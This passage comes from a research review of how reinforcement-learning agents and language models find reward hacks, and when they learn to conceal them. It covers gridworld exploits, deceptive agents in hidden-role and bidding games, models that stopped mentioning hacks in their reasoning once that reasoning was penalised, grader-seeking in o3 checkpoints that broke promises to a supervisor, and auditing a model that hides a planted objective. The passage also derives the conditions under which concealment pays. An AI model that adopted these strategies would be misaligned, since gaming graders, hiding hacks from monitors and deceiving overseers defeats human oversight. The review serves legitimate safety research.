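This explanation fits Island Navigation best. The agent loses a point per step, and the episode ends when it reaches a goal or falls into water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, since drowning quickly loses fewer points than wandering. Reaching the goal earns far more, about 45 points, but only one run of the largest model learned to do it reliably. The observed reward and the hidden score are the same here, so the failure came from poor exploration rather than a flawed reward.

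In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a forbidden area, and the agent loses points for using it only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40, roughly the maximum, but a hidden score of only about 25. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more than the longer path, so further exploration would not remove the incentive to take it. Consistent with this, a prompt telling the model to consider unexplored areas delayed its use of the shortcut but did not prevent it.

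It is less clear whether limited exploration explains the result in Boat Race. Trained agents stepped back and forth over one arrow tile instead of completing laps, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao say that the agents never sampled the better strategy, and they estimate from the original benchmark that the maximum observed reward is about 50. But a larger model that completed laps without any training on the task averaged an observed reward of only 24, with a hidden score of 48. If the episodes were equally long, laps earned barely more observed reward than stepping back and forth, and trying laps more often might have changed little.

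The researchers also added an entropy bonus, a common way to encourage exploration by rewarding a policy for keeping its choices random. A small bonus changed almost nothing, and one ten times larger made the models incoherent. Varying single words at random is a poor way to explore because an alternative route requires many consistent choices in a row.

### Essential steps that earn nothing

Molinghen and Lenaerts studied the opposite problem, in which no early reward guides the agent, and called it *zero-incentive dynamics*. A bottleneck is a smallest set of transitions such that every route from the start to the goal uses at least one of them. The bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its transitions earns more than the usual reward.

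Reward density does not measure how hard a task is to explore, because a task with higher density can be harder. In one example, removing up to four unrewarded transitions from a small grid raised its density from 0.030 to 0.031, yet agents moving at random reached the exit less often. The example doesn't show that adding rewards makes a task harder, since the change in density is tiny and comes from altering the map.

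The main test used a grid with four agents and three coloured lasers. An agent can block a laser of its own colour so that the others can pass, but dies if it enters a beam of another colour. Each agent earns 1 point for collecting a gem or reaching the exit and loses 1 for dying. Getting past a laser earns nothing. The researchers trained five algorithms for 4 million steps with 16 seeds each. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX are general methods for teams of agents, whereas HAVEN and MASER are designed to identify useful subgoals by themselves. Neither subgoal method did better than VDN, which earlier work had found unable to complete the task. When the researchers rewarded each agent's first crossing of each laser, the subgoal methods succeeded every time.

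Molinghen and Lenaerts suggest that HAVEN and MASER need rewards near a subgoal to identify it. Methods that compare successful episodes with failed ones have a similar problem, because here they have no successes to compare. Another approach looks for bottlenecks in a map of the situations visited so far. It found the bottleneck with one agent in a very simple grid, but not with three agents.

The delay experiment, in which later rewards for crossings led to worse policies, also included agents with no added reward. Over 30 seeds per condition, these agents learned much more slowly than agents rewarded immediately. Delay probably hurts because this kind of learning passes credit back one step at a time, and the team does other things between the crossing and the reward. The experiments measured only how often agents reached the exit, so they give no evidence about unintended strategies.

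### Bonuses for novelty

One remedy is to give the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The simplest version counts visits and shrinks the bonus as the count rises. Counting fails when almost every situation is unique, so *random network distillation* uses a prediction error instead. It starts with a neural network $\hat\phi$ that has random, fixed weights, and trains a second network $\phi$ to predict the first one's output in the situations the agent visits. The bonus for situation $s$ is the squared error:

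$$r_{\text{novel}}(s) = \left(\hat\phi(s) - \phi(s)\right)^2$$

The second network gets better at predicting familiar situations, so their bonus falls and unfamiliar ones become more attractive.

The standard test of exploration was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that can require hundreds of precise actions between rewards. A well-known earlier algorithm never scored a point. According to Catacora Ocana and colleagues, random network distillation reached about 11,000 points, more than twice an amateur's score. The method does poorly when irrelevant objects keep moving or when the agent has to retrace its steps. Anderson and colleagues say that a designer could mislead a curious agent with a game that punishes exploration.

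Game testers want agents to find unintended strategies, so their work gives direct evidence on whether curiosity leads agents to them. In *CCPT*, Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022) planted bugs such as missing walls and glitches in a large 3D world, then recorded people reaching four goals in the intended way. They combined a curiosity bonus with a reward for imitating these recordings, and in their own method the balance between the two varied from episode to episode.

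| Training reward | Different states visited | Bugs found | Bugs flagged automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.84 million | 1 | 0 |
| Imitation and curiosity, fixed balance | 1.14 million | 7 | 7 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 million | 10 | 3 |
| Imitation and curiosity, varying balance | 1.91 million | 13 | 13 |

Curiosity greatly increased the number of bugs found, but the agents that covered the most ground found fewer than those that explored near the intended routes. One agent learned to climb over a wall using a glitch that allowed endless jumps. The curious agents without recordings found ten bugs, but only three stood out as suspicious, because there was no intended route to compare them with.

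Testers still use this approach. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes curious agents that cover more of a game than earlier exploration methods do, and pairs of these agents that cover more than a single agent does.

### Searching for something different

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a more radical remedy, *novelty search*, which ignores the objective and rewards only behaviour that differs from what the search has already produced. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes their example of a robot in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. If the score measures distance to the exit, evolution keeps robots that drive into the dead ends and discards those that start on the longer route around them.

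*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared novelty search with surprise search, which rewards behaviour that departs from the predicted trend. In the most misleading maze, searching by distance to the exit never reached it in 100 runs, while novelty search reached it 48 times and surprise search 67 times. These counts don't show whether either method also finds more exploits.

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) report an experiment at the game company Electronic Arts that kept the objective but withheld the reward for strategies that earlier agents had found. They trained a forward to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. The agent earned rewards for goals, for moving the puck towards the goal and for taking promising shots.

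Twenty ordinary training runs with different seeds produced only two patterns, nine with one kind of shot and eleven with another, even though the algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, rewards some randomness. The researchers then trained agents in sequence, giving each new agent no reward for a goal if an earlier agent had used the same type of shot from within 2 metres. Two such sequences found both ordinary patterns and eight more strategies.

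When the team first showed results from this method to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in the same old version. The company did not say which six. At most two can be the patterns from ordinary training, so the wider search must have found at least four of the six. The agents also found ways to score without shooting, which the researchers had not foreseen and their recording system initially missed.

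The search had diminishing returns. In one sequence of 30 agents, 11 never reached the minimum scoring rate of 10%, most of them late in the sequence. The two sequences also found partly different strategies. Fuchs and colleagues therefore warn that an exploit's absence after a repair does not prove that the repair worked.

### Returning before exploring

A novelty bonus disappears as a place becomes familiar, so an agent can stop visiting a promising area before exploring beyond it. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) call this *detachment* in *First return, then explore*. They also describe *derailment*, in which the random actions that help an agent explore also keep it from returning to a distant place.

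Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and the best route to each, grouping similar situations together. It picks a situation from the archive and returns to it before exploring further. In a simulator, it can return by loading a saved state. A second phase trains a policy on the best routes so that the policy can cope with random disturbances.

In the invented task, random choices complete Finish only once in 4,096 episodes. A learner that saves its position after every correct choice and always continues from the furthest point on the route needs about two tries per step, or 24 in all. Returning to saved positions therefore makes the long strategy much easier to find, but the learner still finds the short one, Fake, after about four tries.

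The first version of *Go-Explore* (2019) averaged about 44,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* without special knowledge of the game. The later version, which was given features such as room numbers and keys, averaged 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for placing an object on a particular shelf. PPO never received a reward in a billion frames, and neither did an agent with a bonus based on visit counts. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves, and the trained policies succeeded in 99% of trials. Some routes put the object down gently and others threw it onto the shelf. Both earn the full reward, so a designer who cared about breakage would have to look at the movements. The experiment did not count unintended strategies, but it shows how a goal-only reward combined with wide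 search can produce them.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

Researchers have adapted most of these ideas to language models. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses for uncertainty, rare outcomes, prediction error and differences in meaning. Many newer methods restrict the bonus, because producing something unusual is much easier than solving a hard problem. *CDE* (2025) rewards responses to which the model assigns low probability, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) also caps its bonus, and gives it only for correct solutions.

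Reserving a bonus for correct answers does not prevent every hack. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model rewarded for correct answers and diversity learned to solve the maths problem first and then add random text, which raised its diversity score. When the researchers reduced the bonus for text unrelated to the question, the model added random text that was superficially related to it. Its answers were correct, so a correctness rule would have allowed both tricks. A learned scorer that judged the whole response prevented them.

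The condition also removes the bonus in groups where every attempt fails, which is where a model most needs help. *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only among correct answers, but when every attempt in a group fails, it generates new attempts from partial ones, much as Go-Explore continues from saved positions.

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, move the novelty bonus to a separate model. They first added the bonus, computed by random network distillation, directly to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. This made the models' responses more varied but lowered their maths accuracy compared with plain DAPO, and the models' general abilities fell below those of the starting model. When wrong answers also earned the bonus, training became unstable because a model could raise its reward by producing novel nonsense.

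The method first trains an "explorer" model with the bonus for correct answers. A filter then keeps the shortest correct solution to each problem, if it finishes within a length limit and does not repeat itself. A second model, the "student", learns from up to 500 of these solutions and then continues with ordinary training. With the same total of 300 training steps, split between explorer and student, the method beat plain DAPO on average across five maths tests. It also beat DAPO trained for four times as long.

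The experiment did not count exploits, but it did measure how *faithful* the explorers' reasoning was, meaning how well it supported the final answer. The novelty bonus usually made the reasoning less faithful, though the effect was mild by the last of four rounds. Wider search can therefore find more ways to reach a correct answer without a sound argument. Some of these solutions could reach the student, because the filter checks the answer, length and repetition but not the reasoning. Even so, the students largely avoided the decline in faithfulness.

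All these safeguards rely on a program that can check whether an answer is correct. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) lists as an open problem how to explore without such a program while still limiting reward hacking.

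## When do learners conceal what they are doing?

Many exploits that agents find through exploration stay hidden only until someone looks. Concealment, by contrast, actively misleads an observer. An agent can learn it without intending to deceive anyone, because training only has to give more reward to the attempts that an observer misreads.

### Concealment and unnoticed shortcuts

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects and leaves aside whether an AI system can have intentions. A system sends a signal, such as a statement or an action, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the system, the action is reasonable given the belief, and the belief conflicts with what the system takes to be true. Hallucination does not count as deception because the system produces false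 content but gains nothing from anyone's response to it.

In the invented task, Fake fits this definition if the automatic check counts as a receiver. Loop sends no false signal and would earn the same reward if the designer watched every crossing.

The words "or could do so" make the definition broad. A designer who understood Loop would probably change the rule, so Loop also benefits from going unnoticed. But the agent does nothing to cause the designer's mistake, so Loop is an unnoticed shortcut rather than concealment.

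A short calculation shows when concealment pays. Let $d$ be the probability that an observer notices an unwanted strategy if the agent makes no effort to hide it, and $d'$ the probability if the agent conceals it. Suppose that detection lowers the return by $L$ and that concealment itself costs $k$, for example in extra steps. Concealment then raises the expected return when

$$(d - d')\,L > k$$

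If the observer has no influence on the reward, the loss $L$ is zero and the reward does not favour concealment. A larger penalty makes the unwanted strategy less attractive, but it also increases the benefit of hiding it. Splitting the penalty into smaller ones makes no difference as long as they add up to the same loss.

Timing can affect concealment in two ways. Discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. The concealing action also tends to come before the reward it protects, so training reinforces it only if credit for the reward reaches back to that action. Credit reached back far enough in the loan experiment, where agents left nationality out of their summaries but still used it to decide.

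### A game with hidden roles

An early experiment gave agents a direct reason to hide, because other players could shoot them. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built the game *Rescue the General*, inspired by party games such as Werewolf in which players hide which side they are on. The main scenario has four blue players, one red and one green. The blue players know where a general is and must drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. The red player has to find and kill the general first. The green player harvests trees and has no stake in whether the general is rescued or killed.

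Players see only nearby tiles and cannot talk. Only red players can see which team the others belong to, so blue players have to judge everyone else by how they move and shoot.

The three teams earn their rewards at different times. Red is rewarded only at the end of the game, with 10 points if it kills the general, −10 if blue completes the rescue and 5 if time runs out. Green earns a point each time it harvests a tree. Blue gains or loses up to 10 points at the end, and earns small rewards along the way for reaching the general and moving towards the edge.

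Aitchison and colleagues trained two groups of agents, with four runs in each. In one group, every player earned only the game's ordinary rewards. In the other, red also earned a bonus at every step for actions likely to mislead other players about its role. The bonus depends on how an observer who knows each role's habits would interpret an action. If $\pi_z(a)$ is the probability that a player with role $z$ takes action $a$, and $P(z)$ is the probability the observer currently gives to that role, the observer's belief that the player is red changes by the factor

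$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{red}}(a)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a)\,P(z)}$$

The bonus is $-\log \rho$, which is positive when the action makes the player look less red.

Suppose an observer thinks a player has a 20% chance of being red, 20% green and 60% blue. If red players take a certain action 30% of the time and the others take it 10% of the time, then $\rho$ is 0.3/0.14, or 2.1. The observer's belief in red rises from 20% to 43%, and the bonus is −0.76. An action that green players take 50% of the time and the others 10% has a $\rho$ of 0.56. It lowers the belief in red to 11% and earns a bonus of +0.59. If the observer is already certain that the player is red, $\rho$ is 1 for every action and the bonus is zero, so the agent gains nothing by pretending.

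The researchers scaled the bonus to supply about a quarter of red's reward, so that red would still learn to win. Red's average game score was −8.71 without the bonus and −7.21 with it. Red loses 10 points for a rescue and earns 5 or 10 otherwise, so these averages mean it avoided defeat in roughly 6 to 9% of games without the bonus and 14 to 19% with it. The difference appeared only at the end of training.

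Blue players also became worse at identifying roles. They gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.707 when red had no bonus and 0.617 when it had one. A blue player who relied only on the number of players on each team would average 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that blue did worse against deceptive opponents than it would have without watching the game. The evidence for that is thin, because the 95% confidence interval around 0.617 is ±0.08, which includes 0.659.

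### The team that learned to deceive without a bonus

The researchers calculated the bonus for every player, including those that did not receive it, which gave them a measure of deception separate from the reward. By this measure, red did not learn to deceive when it had only the ordinary game reward. Blue learned to act honestly, since blue players need to recognise each other to move the general. Surprisingly, green started out honest but became steadily more deceptive, although it never received the bonus.

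Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red learned to pass as green, which made blue hostile to green players, so green had to hide its role to survive. This explanation fits the runs in which red earned the bonus better than it fits the other runs, in which red was not deceptive by the same measure. If they are right, green had an incentive to deceive even though its reward rule covered only harvesting trees. Green could not harvest after dying, so hiding its role from blue protected its future reward.

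For red, the researchers suggest that deception was either less useful than they had expected or hard to learn. Red scored better with the bonus, which suggests that deception was hard to learn. A more deceptive strategy would have won slightly more often, but ordinary training did not find it in any of the four runs.

The game doesn't show whether frequent rewards encourage or discourage deception. The bonus came at every step while red's ordinary reward came only at the end, but the bonus also rewarded something new. Comparing the teams doesn't help either, because green and blue both earned rewards during the game, and one became deceptive while the other became honest.

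### Bidding for a contract

A single verdict at the end can favour misleading statements if the judge sees only what the competitors say. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which two language-model agents bid for a client's contract. Each bidder has a private description of its real skills, costs and timelines. The client sees only the bidders' public statements and chooses a winner, while an auditor who also sees the private descriptions counts the false claims. Another language model, GPT-4o, plays both client and auditor.

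After a bidding session, the agent reviews what both sides said and the outcome, reflects on its strategy and rewrites its own instructions. Its model weights stay fixed, so this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The agent judges for itself, without a formula for assigning credit, which statements won or lost the contract, and its conclusions depend on what the model already knows about persuasion.

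In a version that explicitly allowed deception, the model Qwen3-Max-Preview won 12% of bids at first and 56% after revising its instructions. It also made more false claims, in a larger share of its turns. Feedback after the session was therefore enough to strengthen the deception, without a reward for any individual lie.

Ying and colleagues describe this as the spontaneous emergence of deception, but deception was already common before any agent revised its instructions. Even without permission to deceive, the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of single-turn sessions. The revisions made deception more extensive and more successful, which fits the view that the starting policy matters a great deal. The researchers also call deception "evolutionarily stable", but they had each agent revise its instructions only once. One revision can show the direction of change but not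 whether the strategy would last.

When models argued over several turns to win a client's contract, permission to deceive increased the share of turns containing false claims in all seven pairings tested. However, the reported win rate fell in six pairings and stayed the same in the seventh. Bidders are rewarded when the client believes them, and making too many false claims can make them less believable.

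Ying and colleagues did not vary when the client gave its verdict. A verdict after every turn would make the feedback denser, but it would still reward convincing falsehoods if the client saw only the public statements. Letting the client check the private descriptions would remove the advantage of such falsehoods, even if it gave only one verdict at the end.

### Shortcuts that leave performance intact

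A learner can also mislead its evaluators when it has no rival to beat. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trained language models in four environments, each with a different loophole. Nobody told the models to exploit the loopholes. The table describes the shortcut in each environment and who, if anyone, it would mislead.

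| Loophole | Shortcut | Who is misled |
|---|---|---|
| Rules apply only in some contexts | Appearing safe only in situations that resemble a test | Anyone who takes test behaviour as typical |
| The model evaluates itself | Overclaiming that its answers are correct | Anyone who relies on the model's assessment |
| An automatic metric stands in for quality | Copying text to raise the score | Someone who sees only the score, but not a reader of the text |
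| The model can alter its recorded score | Changing the score | Anyone who trusts the record |

Copying text is the clearest case of a shortcut that is unnoticed rather than hidden, since the copying is visible in the output. The first two shortcuts are closer to concealment because the behaviour itself produces the false evidence. Altering the score falls in between. Anyone who inspects what the model did can see the alteration, but a busy designer would check the score instead, and the score is now wrong.

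In some cases, the models' ordinary performance held steady or improved as they learned a shortcut. A designer who tracked only performance would have seen nothing wrong, whether or not the shortcut involved concealment.

The shortcuts could also outlast the training that produced them. They transferred to other settings in limited ways, and student models could acquire them by training on a capable model's examples. In several cases, a shortcut was more persistent when learned through reinforcement learning than when learned from another model's examples. Designers therefore can't assume that later training will remove a shortcut they failed to notice. Removal may be especially hard if a model behaves well whenever the situation resembles a test, because further training in such situations would seldom produce the behaviour it is meant to discourage.

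### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text can reveal a hack that the answer does not. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a language model that monitored coding tasks for reward hacking and did much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. For one trick, it caught 95% of cases with the reasoning and 60% without, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a summary for general readers. Designers might therefore want to penalise any reasoning that mentions a hack.

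*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The case occurred in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

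These percentages measure different things, so converting them to counts helps. Suppose the model produced 100 hacks at the start, and the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Its use of hacking terms fell much more, by 61%, which suggests that it also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned. A designer who counted these terms to measure hacking would have seen an improvement while the total number of hacks rose.

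Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. It is less clear whether the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since hacks can spread simply because they earn reward.

### Where the penalty falls

The replicator equation shows how such a penalty favours silence. A silent hack and an open one earn the same reward for the result, but only the open one loses a penalty $c$. Subtracting their growth rates leaves

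$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_{\text{silent}}}{p_{\text{open}}} = c$$

The reward for honest work does not affect the ratio of silent to open hacks, so silent hacks become relatively more common even if hacking as a whole declines. In Google's run, this ratio rose about 4.5-fold while hacking increased. In the 2025 OpenAI research that Naru News summarises, penalising the reasoning made hacking less frequent, but some hacking continued and mentions of it disappeared from the reasoning. In both cases, the reasoning became a worse guide to hacking.

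The returns in the invented task illustrate the same point. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the reward given on acceptance, Fake has a return of 0.63 and Finish 0.54. Suppose the agent writes out its reasoning and the designer adds a penalty of 0.2 after discounting. Fake is open if the agent admits in its reasoning that the report is false, and silent otherwise.

| What the penalty applies to | Finish | Open Fake | Silent Fake | Best |
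|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 | Either Fake |
| Reasoning that admits the false report | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.63 | Silent Fake |
| The false report itself | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.43 | Finish |

Splitting the penalty into ten parts of 0.02 would not change any of the figures. The ranking depends on whether the penalty applies to the false report or to the agent's description of it. A designer can penalise false reports without catching all of them. For example, inspecting a random tenth of false reports and applying a penalty of 1 to each would lower Fake's return by an average of 0.1, to 0.53, which is just below Finish. The agent could not avoid this penalty by leaving the false report out of its reasoning.

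Silence can occur without a penalty. About one hack in nine was already silent at the start of Google's run. Naru News also reports that Anthropic slipped hints into questions and found that when its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint only about a quarter of the time. A model can therefore have a habit of giving incomplete accounts before a particular reward applies, and a single measurement can't distinguish that habit from learned concealment. Google's evidence is stronger because it covers the share of silent hacks over time and includes a comparison run.

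Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such penalties would also take away some of the best evidence auditors have when they look for hidden objectives.

### How to test the effect of density and timing

None of these experiments measures concealment while changing only the frequency or timing of rewards. The loan experiment comes closest, but it varied how far back in time credit for a reward extended, not when the rewards arrived. The green player in *Rescue the General* would suit a direct test. Researchers could reward it immediately for each tree in one set of runs and give it the same total reward at the end of the game in another, with no discounting and with harvested trees still counted if the player dies. The measure of deception that Aitchison and colleagues calculated for every player would then show whether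 the delay changed how much the green player hides.

A similar test would work for language models that hack programming tasks. Researchers could apply the same total penalty for a discovered hack either at the step where it occurs or at the end of the attempt, then count the hacks that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. They would need to keep the penalty independent of the reasoning in both versions. Otherwise, the pressure not to mention hacks, which Google observed, could hide any effect of timing.

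## How to measure which strategy a learner has found

The experiments so far relied on researchers to recognise hacks, which they cannot do from the training reward curve. The curve's scale depends on the reward design, so *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* warns against comparing reward levels between its three designs.

Agents that behave differently can also produce the same reward curve. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares two versions of an 8-billion-parameter agent. The curves overlapped and ended at the same level, but from about step 20 the agents differed in how random their choices were. Measuring randomness can show that two agents differ, but not what either is doing.

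### Score the intended result separately

One remedy is to score each attempt by what the designer wants and keep that score out of training. In the cyber-defence experiments, this score was the number of captured machines. The grid worlds that Çağatan and Zhao converted to text come from a 2017 collection of nine environments built for this kind of scoring. In five of the nine, the observed reward differs from the hidden score.

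Before training any models, Çağatan and Zhao tested four large ones over 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The prompt described the grid and the available actions but not the goal. The table gives average observed rewards, then average hidden scores.

| Environment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
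| Boat Race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Sokoban | 37.4 / 28.5 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket to make every plant look watered, which raises the observed reward but not the hidden score. In Sokoban, the hidden score also depends on whether the agent pushes a box into a position from which the agent cannot retrieve it.

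A gap between the two numbers shows that something went wrong, but not why. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A model exploiting the supervisor's absence would have taken the long way round when the supervisor was present. These models may not have learned that the shortcut was forbidden.

A good hidden score can mislead too. In Safe Interruptibility, one tile may shut the agent down, and the designer doesn't want the agent to avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as high as possible, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it on purpose.

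Çağatan and Zhao checked whether missing instructions explained the poor results in Boat Race. When they added an instruction to complete laps, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They stress that this was still below the Thinking model's score of 48.4 without the instruction. But the instruction closed just over half of the original gap between the two models, so its absence explained a large part of the Instruct model's poor result.

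The researchers also tested the smaller models before and after reinforcement learning. Before training, these models scored near the minimum and had no comparable gap between observed and hidden scores. The gap appeared after training, so training on the observed reward produced it. This is not evidence that the untrained models had better intentions, because they played too badly to exploit anything. In two environments, the researchers also replaced GRPO with a method that compares individual actions taken from the same position, and the outcome did not change in either.

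Separate scoring only works if the designer can define the intended result in advance and measure it. It also needs to stay separate from development, because developers who use the hidden scores to choose between training runs are selecting for those scores, which makes them easier to game.

### Change the test to separate two explanations

Suppose an agent is rewarded for collecting a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of a level. It may have learned to look for the coin or just to run right, and both strategies earn the same reward in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a well-known case of this in which the agent learned to run right. Moving the coin distinguishes the two strategies, just as swapping the applicant's nationality did in the loan experiment.

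A harder case is telling whether a language model does what its users and developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. Both strategies produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what was intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates them by changing what the model believes about the grader.

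Højmark and colleagues trained the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that describe what the grader prefers. The documents never show an AI model acting on these preferences, so the trained model has no such behaviour to copy. The researchers used documents because models often recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and do what they think the tester wants. Stating the preference in the prompt is simpler, though, and sometimes works. In one test, a user asked for an odd number while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

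Changing the belief about the grader alone was not enough, because models assumed that other parties shared the preference. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ and another party $D$ prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of outputs with feature $f$, the model's preference for the grader is

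$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A model that always follows the grader scores 1, one that always follows the other party scores −1, and one that ignores both scores 0. The researchers mostly report the difference in log-odds instead, because a share already near 0 or 100% can't move much further toward that limit.

### Four stages of one o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run in the lineage of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The features were three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions,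 and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all the tasks, the preference for the grader over each of the three other parties grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, with an estimated probability of an increase above 99.9% in each case. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read about. The increase was clear in short Python problems but uncertain in a set of realistic programming exercises, where its estimated probability ranged from 60% to 81%.

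The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. To finish a task, the model needed a tool that it had to promise a supervisor never to use. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
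|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned either belief, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

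### Controls and objections

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, because the original model favoured the grader and the training did move it towards users.

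They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack programming tasks. The average preference for the grader, measured on one feature, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Redwood had independently judged that the first model had learned to hack more strongly.

The most serious rival explanation for the o3 result is that later checkpoints were better at recalling the documents. Among the longest pieces of reasoning in ten of the task sets, the share that mentioned the documents' claims did rise, from about 1% to 11%. When the researchers kept only attempts that recalled the preferences correctly, the increase in the o3 result remained, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each pair. But this filter left at most 1.1% of the early attempts in any of those ten sets, so the check rests on little data.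 Neither the length of the reasoning nor the use of log-odds explained the increase.

Most of the measurements come from a single trained copy per setting. The researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model and got rates between 82% and 86%, but the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so fully independent repeats would probably vary more. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the method extensively before it worked, so if they found no preference for the grader in a new model, the model may not have one or the documents may be at fault.

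The study covers one training run and mostly short tasks. It did not vary the reward, so it cannot show whether the frequency or timing of rewards contributed to the change. A preference for the grader is also different from hacking. A model can learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without any belief about graders, and this method could miss that behavior.

### Audit a model that has a planted objective

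Højmark and colleagues knew which question to ask, but auditors often do not. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective nobody had described to them. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. A reward model is a learned scorer that stands in for human judgement during training.

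Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about 52 faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the faults. It also began to exploit the other five, and even new faults that it read about in a news article during a test, so it had learned a general objective of exploiting faults rather than just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when questioned.

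Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. To succeed, a team had to trace a given odd behaviour to the supposed faults and list more than 90% of them. Each team's hours are counted until it discovered that the model knew about the faults.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | An internal feature linked to reward-model faults | 1.5 | 1.5 |
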